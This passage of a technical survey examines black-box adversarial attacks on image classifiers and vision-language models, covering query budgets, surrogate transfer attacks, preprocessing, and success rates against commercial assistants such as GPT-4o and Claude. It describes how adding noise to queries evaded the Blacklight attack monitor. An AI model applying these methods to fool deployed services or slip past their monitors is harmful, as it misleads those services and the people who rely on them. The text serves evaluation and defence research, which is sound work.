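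HopSkipJump, a widely used attack from 2020, repeats this cycle of sampling, stepping and searching. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that search over directions from the original picture instead. Once an attacker knows the distance to the boundary in one direction, a single query can test a slightly different direction at the same distance. If the target mislabels the picture at that point, the boundary is at least as close in the new direction. Measuring the new distance exactly takes another binary search.

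### Missing scores and starting pictures

A score-based attack on a bare network can use the confidences of all classes, but Suya and colleagues note that Clarifai's models returned confidences for at most 200 classes, and that Google Cloud Vision had tens of thousands of possible labels. This makes little difference to untargeted attacks, because most score-based methods then need only the confidence of the correct class, which stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds.

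A targeted attack is harder. Suppose the attacker wants the beagle labelled "teapot", but the service returns only the five most likely classes and all five are dogs. Small changes to the picture may raise the confidence in "teapot", but she can't see the increase. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a picture of the target class and gradually making it look like the original, while keeping the target class among the returned results. This attack doesn't require the complete vector, but the attacker must have a picture that the service already labels "teapot".

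*GuidedRay* tests how much such a picture helps. The experimenters took 5,000 pictures from each of three datasets and gave each picture a random target class. They then changed every pixel in the direction of a second picture, using only whether the pixel should get brighter or darker, and checked whether any size of change produced the target class. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this worked 10.1% of the time when the second picture came from the target class and 0.5% when it came from another class. On CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, the rates were 38.7% and 21.5%. Using a picture from the target class therefore multiplied the success rate by about 20 on ImageNet, which has more classes, and by about 1.8 on CIFAR-10.

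A suitable teapot picture is easy to find for the photo service, but an attacker targeting a face-recognition system may need a photograph of a particular person that the system accepts. Xu and colleagues take their starting pictures from the dataset's training set, which an outsider may not have access to, although a similar picture from elsewhere might work just as well.

### How many queries an attacker gets

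The Boundary Attack, which introduced the decision-based approach, at first needed more than 100,000 queries to reliably find very small changes to ImageNet pictures. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), later methods reduced the number by a factor of between ten and a thousand. Recent attacks that see only labels still assume very different budgets:

| Attack | Goal | Query budgets per picture | Starting picture |
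|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Untargeted | 2,000 to 10,000 | Not required from a chosen class |
| Xu and colleagues | Targeted | 2,000 to 20,000 | One from the target class |
| *GuidedRay* | Targeted | 500 to 5,000 | At least one from the target class |
| *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* | Untargeted | 5 to 40,000 | None |

Which attack looks best can depend on the query budget. Xu and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with their own ARS-OPT on Inception-v4, an ImageNet classifier. After 2,000 queries, HopSkipJump had the smaller average L2 change, at 44.5 against 46.6 for ARS-OPT. After 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT had the smaller change, at 9.3 against 11.7.

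Readers also need to check what a budget counts. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) limits the total number of queries and points out that one iteration of an attack may use several. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts six methods that read the returned probabilities, and allows each at most Q queries per update, so an attack that needs 20 updates may use up to 20Q queries. Readers therefore learn little about how many queries an attack uses from a limit on iterations or updates unless the paper converts that limit into queries.

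Many attacks count all queries equally, but a real service may not. *Rewriting the Budget* considers targets for which some answers are worse for the attacker than others. For example, a moderation service might close an account that uploads several banned pictures but ignore any number of harmless ones. An attacker who runs a binary search between a banned picture and a version that passes will submit many pictures that the service classifies as banned. A method that uses more queries could be safer for her if fewer of them trigger a penalty.

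The service may also look for suspicious sequences of similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026) tests such a monitor on five attacks, with 20 sequences for each. On average, the monitor identified attack sequences within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. If a service blocked accounts at that point, an attacker with one account could not make the number of queries that most of the budgets in the table allow.

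Attackers can adapt, however. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports a test against an older monitor called Blacklight, with a limit of 100 queries. Blacklight detected every run of most earlier attacks, usually within about ten queries. When the researchers added random noise to the queries of their own attack, Blacklight detected none of its runs, and the attack succeeded on up to 43% of pictures. The researchers also tested four commercial image-labelling services, including Google Cloud Vision. With an L-infinity limit of 0.05, the version of their attack that adjusts to each picture succeeded on 75% to 100% of pictures, using about 20 queries on average. A limit of a few dozen queries therefore no longer gives services like these much protection against untargeted attacks.

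### Tuning queries left out of the count

An attack's best settings, such as its step size, depend on the target, and the reported query count may leave out the trial queries needed to find them.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried five settings for each of four decision-based attacks. The best setting usually reduced the final change to the input by a factor of about 1.5. The largest reduction was for a modified HopSkipJump attack on a classifier that compressed its input, where the average L2 change fell from 22.2 with the default setting to 1.5 with the best one, a factor of 15.

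The paper reports results at 5,000 queries per picture, on 1,000 pictures. Running one attack with one setting therefore took 5 million queries, and trying five settings to find the best took 25 million. The paper openly describes this search and says that an attacker would not know the best setting beforehand. It suggests that she first use some queries to tune the attack on a few pictures.

The number of extra queries per picture depends on how many pictures she attacks. If she tests the five settings on ten pictures, with 5,000 queries for each test, tuning takes 250,000 queries. If she then attacks 1,000 pictures, this adds 250 queries per picture, or 5% of the reported budget. If she attacks just one, her total rises from 5,000 queries to 255,000.

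Whether an attack's query count includes the queries used to tune it can matter a lot at small budgets, as the two versions of the attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* show. Both divide the picture into blocks, and the best block size varies between targets. One version uses the fixed size that had the highest average success rate in the experiments. The other chooses a size for each picture, which takes about 15 queries on standard models and 25 on models trained to resist attacks, and it counts these queries. Against a standard ImageNet classifier with a limit of five queries, the fixed version succeeded on 20.5% of pictures and the self-adjusting version on none. With 50 queries, the self-adjusting version succeeded on 55% and the fixed version on 51.5%. The fixed version's five-query result is possible only for an attacker who already knows a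 good block size, which she would normally have to learn from earlier queries.

Tuning can also make a comparison between attacks unfair. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a well-tuned Boundary Attack beat two newer attacks run with default settings in most of their tests on systems that resized pictures. Researchers who tune their own method but not the others could therefore report an improvement that comes entirely from the tuning.

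However, choosing a good setting doesn't always require knowledge of the target. Sitawarin and colleagues also found that one of HopSkipJump's step settings almost always worked better at 1,000 to 10,000 than at its default of 10, whatever the preprocessing. An attacker who follows this general advice needs no specific knowledge of her target and has no tuning queries of her own to count.

### When extra feedback makes an attack look worse

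Of the 164 attacks in the survey, only the one by Ilyas and colleagues was designed for a service that returns a few top confidences, though many real services do this. It uses NES, a method of estimating gradients from random directions. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square attack to the same setting. Like the NES attack, theirs starts from a picture of the target class and moves it towards the original. They found that the NES attack's fixed rule for when to move closer did not work for Square, so they used a threshold that halves after ten failed attempts in a row.

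The adapted Square attack and NES were compared in targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries, where the attacker saw only the top label and its confidence. The Square attack did much better than NES as the number of queries grew, and eventually succeeded on more than 30% of pictures. But it mostly did worse than SignFlip, a decision-based attack that uses only the label.

This result is odd because an attacker who receives "teapot, 0.64" can discard the number and run SignFlip, so the best possible attack with the confidence must be at least as good as the best possible attack without it. SignFlip's win shows that the two confidence-based attacks made poor use of the confidence values. One likely reason is that the Square attack was designed to start from the original picture and change its label, whereas decision-based attacks were designed to shrink a change while keeping a label.

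Suya and colleagues tried to improve the label-only approach by also using the confidence, and found this was not straightforward, so it is still unclear how much a single confidence helps an attacker. The complete vector of confidences is certainly valuable. They report that the best attacks using it almost always succeeded within 10,000 queries, while the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time.

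*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than decision-based ones. That is a reasonable generalization, because scores give the attacker more information, but it does not predict which of two particular algorithms will do better. In the ballot study, Acharya and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. One of their classifiers still read 50.0% of bubbles correctly under the Square attack, which uses probabilities, and 49.4% under ADBA, a label-only attack. The probabilities gave the Square attack no visible advantage, but this does not show that they were worthless, because both attacks may have reached the same limit.

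An evaluation of a score-based attack should also include the best decision-based attacks, since an attacker who sees scores could use any of them. If the score-based attack does worse, it has not yet benefited from its extra access. If it does better, some of its advantage may come from the extra feedback rather than the algorithm, so the evaluation also needs to compare it with other attacks that receive the same feedback. Suya and colleagues recommend the same approach for surrogate models, where giving a simple rival the same resources overturned a published ranking.

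Even when attacks get identical feedback and the same budget, their ranking can depend on whether the attacker most needs to save queries or computing time. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier. One uses Bayesian optimisation, building a statistical model of the target to choose each query. It did better than the other attack, RayS, when queries were scarce. But it needs much more computing time, and RayS was well ahead when they compared success after equal running times. An attacker who has the target in an enclave on her own machine would probably prefer RayS, while a customer who pays for every query might prefer the Bayesian attack.

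The SignFlip result also complicates Carlini and colleagues' test for gradient masking, in which a black-box attack beating a gradient attack is a warning sign. SignFlip beat two attacks that had more information than it did, even though no defence was involved. Before blaming masked gradients, a tester should check that the gradient attack is strong, with well-chosen settings and enough steps.

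## Surrogate models and knowledge of the training data

An attacker who gets few or no answers from the target can practise on a network of her own. A transfer attack on the photo service has four steps:

1. She trains or downloads a surrogate model.
2. She feeds it the beagle photograph and computes the gradient of the surrogate's loss.
3. She moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises this loss, keeps the total change within her limit, and repeats.
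4. She uploads the finished picture to the service.

Step 3 can be written as

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ̂, xₖ, y))),

where θ̂ stands for the surrogate's weights, α is the step size, and "clip" pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than ε. If she has several surrogates, she can average their losses.

The attack works better the more closely the surrogate's gradient agrees with the target's. For a three-pixel picture, the surrogate's gradient might be (2, −1, 0.5) and the target's (1.5, −0.5, −1). If each pixel can change by at most 0.04, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to brighten the first and third pixels and darken the second. This raises the target's loss by about 0.04 × (1.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.04. With the target's own gradient, the attacker would have darkened the third pixel too, raising the loss by about 0.12.

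A transfer attack counts as black-box because the attacker never reads the target's parameters. A pure transfer attack makes no queries, so it always meets the requirement that the target affects the run only through its answers. How black-box the attack is then depends on S, the prior knowledge, most of which is contained in the surrogate. The surrogate may have the target's training data, label set or input size, a similar architecture, or even some of the same weights.

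The choice of how many steps to run can also depend on information about the target. Suya and colleagues found that transfer attacks fooled their surrogates almost at once, but that success on the target often kept rising long afterwards. One attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% with more steps. But against a target trained to resist attacks, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the surrogate's loss kept improving. A researcher who reports the result at the best step has used the target's outputs to find that step, which an attacker without queries can't do.

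### How much data, and how similar

Suya and colleagues judge the quality of an attacker's data by its overlap with the target's training distribution, in both the pictures and the labels:

- With no overlap, neither the pictures nor the labels match.
- With partial overlap, some of the pictures or labels do. The company may have included a public dataset in its private collection, for example.
- With complete overlap, the attacker has the target's training data itself or a sample from the same source.

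The survey classifies the quantity of data only as enough or too little to train a useful surrogate. It sets no fixed threshold, but suggests that one could require the surrogate's accuracy to be within some margin of the target's.

These three kinds of overlap, two quantities and four kinds of access make 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them:

| Attacker's data | No queries | Label only | Top few confidences | All confidences |
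|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap, too little | Studied | Studied | Studied | Studied |
| No overlap, enough | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Partial overlap, too little | Studied | Empty | Empty | Studied |
| Partial overlap, enough | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Complete overlap, too little | Studied | Studied | Empty | Studied |
| Complete overlap, enough | Studied | Studied | Empty | Studied |

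The top row includes attackers with no data at all, which makes it look better covered than it is. All eight combinations with plenty of imperfectly matching data are empty. Suya and colleagues consider this perhaps the most relevant situation in practice, since anyone can collect many vaguely suitable pictures from the internet but few people can sample from a company's private collection. Among attacks without queries, the most studied setting was complete data overlap and a ready-made surrogate. These gaps are in the literature up to 2023.

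An attacker who doesn't know what is in a target's training data may still have data that overlaps with it. This could be true even of GPT-4, whose training data is secret and which the survey gives as an example of a target with no overlap. If a company and an attacker both collect millions of pictures from the web, their collections may be very similar without either of them knowing. The attacker then has no secret knowledge to declare, but her success still depends on that similarity, and another target's training data might not be similar to hers.

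### Downloaded models and shared weights

Many attackers download a surrogate model without having any training data. Suya and colleagues reason that such an attacker still benefits from the data indirectly, because the surrogate's weights store much of the important information in it. They therefore record her initial quantity of data as zero, but judge its quality by the data used to train the surrogate. If she downloads an ImageNet classifier to attack another ImageNet classifier, they count the overlap with the target's training data as complete, even if she has no ImageNet images herself.

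The rule is sensible, but it works less well when the attacker's model and the target start from the same public model. Suppose a clinic downloads a network trained on public photographs and fine-tunes it (continues its training) on 50,000 private pictures of skin conditions. The attacker downloads the same network and fine-tunes it on 5,000 skin pictures from the web. Both models learned from the same public photographs and from similar but not identical skin pictures, so "partial overlap" seems the natural classification.

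A second attacker might train a new network from scratch on the same public photographs and then on the same 5,000 skin pictures. The rule classifies both attackers the same way because their data is identical, even though only the attacker who downloaded the clinic's starting model has a surrogate that began with the clinic's weights. The rule accounts for knowledge of data that reaches the attacker through weights, but not for knowledge of the weights themselves.

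The difference is greatest if the clinic freezes the downloaded layers and trains only a small final layer. The attacker then holds an exact copy of nearly the whole target. She never accessed the clinic's system, but she computes gradients through most of its parameters, which a black-box attacker is not supposed to be able to do.

Whether this is a hidden assumption depends, as with a guessed feature list, on how she chose the model. If the clinic's documentation named it, that fact belongs in S. If she would have picked the same popular model for any skin classifier, there is no hidden assumption to declare. Her reported success rate can still mislead, because it depends on which targets she tests. Suppose that 30% of clinics use that model, and that the attack succeeds 90% of the time against them and 20% of the time against the others. Her success rate against a randomly chosen clinic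 is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%, but a paper that tests only clinics using the shared model would report 90%.

### Standard and strict transfer

In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) measured how much transfer attacks depend on shared training data. In their standard black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the target's gradients and assumes nothing about its architecture, but her surrogate is trained on exactly the same dataset as the target. They point out that researchers often overlook this last condition. In their "strict" settings, the surrogate's training data or labels differ from the target's.

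For several of the surrogate's internal layers, they train small helper networks to detect whether the layer's output resembles that of, say, a teapot picture. They then alter the beagle photograph until its output at all those layers resembles a teapot's. Training the helpers requires the surrogate's training data, so a downloaded model alone would not be enough. In the standard setting, the target was trained on the same data.

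In the standard setting, all the models were trained to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and each pixel could change by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the strongest version of the attack produced the chosen wrong label on a DenseNet-121 target 57.9% of the time, against 3.0% for an older method that used only the surrogate's final output. Each figure averages 75,000 attempts. But the researchers had chosen which layers to attack by testing this same pair of models on separate images. With the same layers, the attack succeeded 51.6% of the time on ResNet-152, 43.5% on VGG16 and 22.9% on MobileNetV2. These three figures are better estimates of an attacker's success against a target she hasn't tuned the attack on.

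The architecture mattered too. A DenseNet-121 surrogate succeeded on 77.1% of attempts against DenseNet-201, a larger network of the same design, but on 50.1% or fewer against the three targets with other designs. When the researchers attacked with groups of surrogates, adding a network from the target's family usually improved the results most. An attacker who knows the family therefore has an advantage, even if she claims in her threat model to assume nothing about the architecture.

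For the strict tests, Inkawhich and colleagues built two smaller datasets, A and B, from ImageNet. Each has 15 broad classes, ten of which have the same name in both datasets but contain different pictures. For example, "bird" includes jays and magpies in A, and robins and chickadees in B. The table shows how often the attack made a DenseNet-121 target output the chosen label, always with a ResNet-50 surrogate.

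| Target's data | Surrogate's data | Strongest multi-layer attack with final output | Older output-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | 78.5% | 21.4% |
| B | A | 63.1% | 11.7% |
| A | A | 77.8% | 19.2% |
| A | B | 56.2% | 11.4% |

When the surrogate and target shared no training images, the stronger attack lost between 20% and 28% of its successes, and the older attack lost over 40%. The size of the loss depends on the attack, so a paper can't rely on a figure that another paper measured for a different attack.

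Training a surrogate on the target's pictures does not guarantee a stronger attack. ImageNet contains every picture in dataset B, but the best attack built on a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet succeeded only 45.5% of the time against the B target. The surrogate trained on dataset A, which contains none of B's pictures, reached 63.1%, probably because its task was more like the target's, with 15 broad classes instead of 1,000 narrow ones. Against a target trained on all of ImageNet, surrogates trained on A or B succeeded at most 12.6% of the time, and a surrogate with 20 classes did about twice as well. A single scale from "no overlap" to "complete overlap" does not separate overlap in pictures from overlap in labels.

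Even the tests with no shared pictures were easier than many real attacks. Both datasets came from ImageNet, so the same people had collected and labelled the pictures in the same way, and the datasets shared two thirds of their labels. By the survey's definitions, this is partial overlap. An attacker targeting a model trained on a company's private data could succeed considerably less often.

### Giving surrogates to an older query attack

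Surrogates can also help an attacker who can query the target, by suggesting which changes to try. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) proposed ODS-RGF, an attack that estimates the target's gradient from several trial directions. It uses surrogates to find directions that change the network's outputs in varied ways, instead of choosing them at random. They compared it with the Square attack, which used no surrogates.

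One of their tests used 300 ImageNet pictures with randomly chosen target labels, an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and up to 60,000 queries per picture. The target was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and ODS-RGF used four surrogates trained on the same dataset. Square succeeded on every picture with an average of 2,317 queries, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7% with an average of 1,242.

Suya and colleagues tested the Square attack with the same four surrogates. They built an adversarial example on the surrogates, submitted it, and ran Square only if it failed. This simple hybrid succeeded on every picture with an average of 117 queries, less than a tenth of what ODS-RGF needed. The idea had been published before ODS-RGF.

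| Attack | Surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square after a transfer attempt | Four | 100% | 117 |

A rough calculation suggests that the saving came from surrogates so similar to the target that most pictures needed no search. If the transfer attempt takes one query and the search after each failure takes the usual 2,317, an average of 117 means that only about 5% of the attempts failed.

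Tashiro and colleagues disclosed the difference. Their table lists the number of surrogates for each attack, and they describe ODS-RGF and Square only as "comparable" under the L-infinity norm. ODS-RGF had a much larger lead under the L2 norm, where it needed 1,285 queries and Square needed 11,647, and the hybrid's result does not cover that case. The reversal does show that a declared assumption can still make a comparison unfair if only one attack benefits from it.

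Poor surrogates also seem to hurt query attacks less than pure transfer attacks. Tashiro and colleagues trained surrogates on 100 ImageNet classes absent from the test pictures and used them to guide the label-only Boundary Attack. After 10,000 queries in the targeted setting, the median L2 change was 27.05 without surrogates, 8.39 with the mismatched ones and 3.76 with surrogates trained on the full dataset. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on ImageNet helped a label-only attack on CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures from the web. In both cases, the attacker uses the surrogate only to suggest directions and queries the target to find out which ones work, which a pure transfer attacker cannot do.

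Surrogates still need some similarity to the target. When Tashiro and colleagues used networks with random weights as surrogates, the directions no longer produced varied outputs on the target. The test on CLIP also used only pictures that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, which excluded pictures on which the models already disagreed.

### Attacks on commercial vision-language models

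Recent transfer attacks mostly target vision-language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions about pictures. Many such models have a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers that the language model takes as input. The attacker alters a photograph until a surrogate encoder gives it nearly the same numbers as a picture of something else, and hopes the target will describe the other picture.

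The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, whose encoder is public. Many open vision-language models were built on CLIP, so an attack tested on them may have the same problem as the clinic's frozen layers. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) write that most studies of attacks through the encoder assume that the target's encoder is the same as the surrogate's or very similar. Their threat model allows no queries and no knowledge of the target's encoder, but their attack begins by asking a captioning model, such as GPT-4o, to describe the picture. This would be a query if GPT-4o were also the target. They found that changing the captioning model made almost no difference, which is good evidence that the attack doesn't depend on such a query.

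*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies agents that are supposed to respect price limits, suggests how much an attack gains when the target's encoder matches the surrogate's. The attack succeeded 82% of the time when the target used the reference CLIP encoder, but only 52% with the related encoder EVA-CLIP, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT. The paper calls this test preliminary. In another test, against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 13% or 16% of the time with a single surrogate, depending on which was used, and 41% with both. Adding two more surrogates raised this only to 45%.

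For commercial models, attackers generally don't know whether their encoders match the target's. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the targets' architectures and training data as unknown. Its attack, M-Attack, used three CLIP encoders and changed each pixel by at most 16 of 255 levels. It succeeded on 95% of 100 pictures against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5. A language model judged success by comparing the target's descriptions of two pictures, the altered one and the one it was meant to resemble.

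The attack's success against Claude depended heavily on one surrogate. CLIP's encoders cut a picture into square patches before processing it, and one of the three used patches 32 pixels wide. When Li and colleagues removed that encoder, success against Claude 3.5 fell from 26% to 3%, while success against GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 91%. (The 26% comes from the standard step size, and the 29% from a smaller step that the researchers used for Claude because it worked better.) CLIP surrogates can evidently do better against Claude 3.5, since *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports 80% success with CLIP alone, although it scores success differently.

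Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, examined the choice of surrogates more closely by testing pairs of encoders on three commercial models from 2024 and 2025. These included pairs of DINOv2 encoders, which, unlike CLIP, are trained on images without captions.

| Pair of surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
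|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 59% | 70% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 91% | 16% |
| CLIP, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 92% | 6% |
| DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 81% | 5% |

Since DINOv2 worked almost as well as CLIP against GPT-4o, a successful attack with CLIP surrogates is poor evidence that the target contains CLIP. Against Claude 3.7, the patch size made far more difference than the training method. Claude's encoder may use large patches, or coarse changes may survive its preprocessing better. The table is consistent with both explanations. Either way, an attacker who didn't know which surrogates to pick could have scored 5% instead of 70%.

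Zhao and colleagues chose their encoders partly from such results. They tested four pairs of encoders and then six groups of four on the three commercial models, and kept the group with the most balanced performance. At 100 pictures per test, that is about 3,000 answers from commercial models. The usual description of a transfer attack doesn't count these as queries, but an attacker would need either those answers or the published table. The choice mattered less among the groups of four than among the pairs, since the groups' success against Claude 3.7 ranged only from 59% to 73%.

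The group they chose contains only CLIP encoders, and it worked on newer models that they hadn't used to choose it. Their improved attack, M-Attack-V2, succeeded on 60% of pictures against GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. When they added DINOv2 and the small open vision-language model InternVL3-1B to the surrogates, these figures rose to 73%, 75% and 99%. Dissimilar surrogates helped when added to CLIP, even though a pair of them alone had failed against Claude 3.7. The researchers also picked the step size that did best on two of the newer targets, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the attack performed similarly at other step sizes.

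The similarity between a surrogate and a commercial target can change whenever the company releases a new model. The original M-Attack succeeded on 95% of pictures against GPT-4o but 40% against GPT-6 Astra, while its success rate rose from 29% against Claude 3.5 to 85% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Different language models judged the older and newer results, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a stricter or more lenient judge could not explain both such a large fall and such a large rise. An attacker with the same surrogates and the same declared knowledge would have found Claude the harder target in 2025 and GPT the harder one in 2026.

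## Preprocessing and the boundary of the box

Whether an attacker works out her changes on a surrogate or by sending queries, those changes have to get through the target's preprocessing before they can affect the answer. For the photo service, the pipeline is

F(x) = f(t(x)), or F = f∘t for short,

where x is the uploaded picture, t is the preprocessing, and f is the network together with the rule that picks a label.

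A customer of the service can change only x, but in many experiments the attack changes t(x) and passes the result to f. Such an attack has access to the inside of F, even though it never reads f's weights. With the beagle photograph, it searches about a twentieth as many numbers as an attack on x would, it makes no changes that the resizing would discard, and its changes reach the network unaltered.

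How serious this is depends on t. A customer can upload a picture that is already 224 pixels wide, which ordinary resizing doesn't change. An attacker who knows the right size can therefore choose the network's input directly, without breaking into the system. She can declare this prior knowledge as part of S.

No customer can get certain other kinds of inside access, however much she knows. Suppose an attack adds 0.05 to a pixel with brightness 0.98. The result, 1.03, would be level 263 in an image file whose levels stop at 255. A network running on a laptop will still return an answer for 1.03, and an attack that uses this answer has more than oracle access to F.

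### The same attacks on a network and through a service

Security practitioners had noticed the problem by 2020, when a Black Hat talk, *Attacking And Defending Machine Learning Applications Of Public Cloud*, contrasted an attacker who controls the model's input with one whose image a cloud service may resize, crop or blur first. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström argued in *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022) that researchers had overestimated black-box attacks by ignoring such steps, and returned to the argument in a workshop paper, *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025).

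Wu and colleagues name six papers from 2018 to 2020 whose attacks, they say, relied on information that a black-box attacker doesn't have. Among them are the papers that introduced the Square attack, SimBA, Bandits and the NES attack. They describe three mistakes:

- Some attacks change the picture after resizing. This assumes that the attacker knows the network's input size, and it gives her a smaller space to search.
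- Many experiments skip image encoding. Customers often send JPEG files to services such as Google Cloud Vision, and JPEG compression throws away fine detail, which may include part of the attacker's change.
- Some attacks send impossible pixel values. Bandits, for example, does not keep brightness within the valid range while it estimates gradients.

Common software makes these mistakes easy. Programs written with PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, usually decode, resize and crop each picture as they load it. The network is then a function that accepts any block of numbers of the right size, including numbers that an image file could not store. A researcher who writes an attack on this function is attacking f, and may never think about t.

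Experiments on bare networks are also much faster. Wu and colleagues estimate that a local network on a graphics processor handles over 100 queries per second, while a cloud service takes between half a second and two seconds per query. An attack with 1,000 queries therefore takes less than ten seconds locally and between 8 and 33 minutes through a service, unless the attacker sends several at once.

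To measure the difference, they built their own image-labelling service, DeepAPI, and ran it on Microsoft's Azure cloud with three well-known ImageNet classifiers. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each from a different class, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per picture. They compared the results with those of attacks on local models.

| Attack | Method | Result through the service |
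|---|---|---|
| SimBA | Changes one number at a time and keeps changes that lower the confidence | Similar success, at about 5% |
| Square | Repaints random squares | Lower success and more queries |
| Bandits | Estimates gradients, using earlier estimates as a guide | Much lower success |

Wu and colleagues attribute Square's decline to the larger search space and Bandits' to the way the service shrinks images. The service uses bilinear interpolation, which reads only some of the uploaded pixels. The gradient is zero at all the others, which makes the gradient hard for Bandits to estimate.

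The experiment shows that attacks can do worse through a service, but it doesn't show which step is responsible. Moving from the local model to DeepAPI both puts resizing after the attack and forces the attacker to send valid, encoded pictures. The explanation for Bandits is plausible, but the one for Square is less convincing, because Square sets the area of its first squares as a fraction of the picture. A square covering 5% of a large upload still covers about 5% after resizing. Adding the steps one at a time would have shown whether resizing or encoding weakened the attacks more.

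SimBA's result is weak evidence about whether the attack is immune to preprocessing. Its success rate was 5%, or about 50 of 1,000 pictures, so even if the service had halved that rate, it would have fallen by only 2.5 percentage points. The average number of queries could not have risen much either, because about 95% of attacks had already used all 1,000 queries allowed.

The query limit probably explains most of SimBA's failures. With 1,000 queries, it can change at most 1,000 of the network's 150,528 input numbers, each by up to 0.05, so the L2 norm of the total change is at most √1,000 × 0.05 ≈ 1.6. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced SimBA, allowed up to 10,000 steps for untargeted attacks and 30,000 for targeted ones.

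Wu and colleagues also describe their study as the first of online black-box attacks on cloud services, but two of the papers they criticise had already included such attacks. Ilyas and colleagues fooled Google Cloud Vision in 2018, and the SimBA paper tested its attack on the same service. Those attacks went through Google's whole pipeline, so they provide evidence about a deployed service, unlike the same papers' success rates on networks tested on their own.

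Preprocessing can also distort an experiment before the attack begins. *Square Attack* (2019) points out that the code for Bandits left out standardisation, a routine rescaling of pixel values, when it selected the pictures that the network classified correctly. The network was given those pictures in a form it had not been trained on, so the code could have selected the wrong ones.

### The cost of not knowing how the target resizes

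Sitawarin and colleagues isolated the effect of preprocessing more cleanly by keeping the network and attack algorithm fixed and changing only t. In their terms, an unaware attack ignores the preprocessing and works on the full-size upload, while an aware attack uses knowledge of t. For both, they measured the L2 norm of the final change to the upload, so the aware attack had no advantage from being measured on a smaller image.

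Their aware attack on a service that resizes has three steps:

1. The attacker shrinks the photograph herself, using the same method as the service, to get t(x).
2. She runs an ordinary decision-based attack on this small picture. The service's resizing has no effect on her queries, because they already have the right size. She ends up with a small adversarial picture, z′.
3. She calculates the smallest change to the original photograph that will make it shrink to z′, which takes no further queries.

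For the third step, she can write resizing as multiplication by a matrix M, so that t(x) = Mx. The smallest change is then

δ = M⁺(z′ − t(x)),

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a matrix that picks out the solution with the smallest L2 norm when many would work. If the attacker only wants the service to mislabel some picture of a beagle, she can skip this step and upload z′. She needs it if the picture has to stay at full size, for example because the service also displays it to other users.

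Nearest-neighbour resizing, the simplest case, shrinks a picture from 1024 to 224 pixels on each side by keeping about one pixel in 21. An attacker who is aware of the resizing changes only the pixels that the service keeps, so the L2 norm of the change is the same on the upload as on the small picture. Untargeted HopSkipJump needed an average change of 3.6 on the network without resizing and 3.7 when it accounted for the resizing.

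The unaware attacker doesn't know which pixels the service keeps, so her changes are spread over the whole upload. If she changes every pixel by a similar amount, a, the L2 norm of the change is proportional to 1024a on the upload but only 224a on what the network receives. To have the same effect, her change must therefore have an L2 norm 1024/224 ≈ 4.57 times as large as one confined to the pixels the service keeps. Multiplying 3.6 by 4.57 gives about 16.5, the value Sitawarin and colleagues measured.

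Bilinear resizing forces both attackers to make larger changes. In the version tested, each pixel of the small picture is a weighted average of four pixels in the upload. If the four weights are equal, the aware attacker has to raise all four pixels by 0.1 to raise the average by 0.1, which gives an L2 norm of 0.2 instead of 0.1. The weights are usually unequal, and the increase over the whole picture is a factor of about 1.57. The expected average change is therefore 3.6 × 1.57 ≈ 5.7, and the measured average was 6.0.

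For the unaware attacker, averaging also partly cancels random changes, leaving about 66% of their size. The change she needs should therefore grow by a factor of 4.57/0.66 ≈ 6.9, to about 24.8. She actually needed 25.5.

The same calculations work for other image sizes and for a service that crops the edges instead of resizing. The measured columns give the average L2 change for untargeted HopSkipJump with its best settings.

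| Preprocessing | Unaware, predicted | Unaware, measured | Aware, predicted | Aware, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
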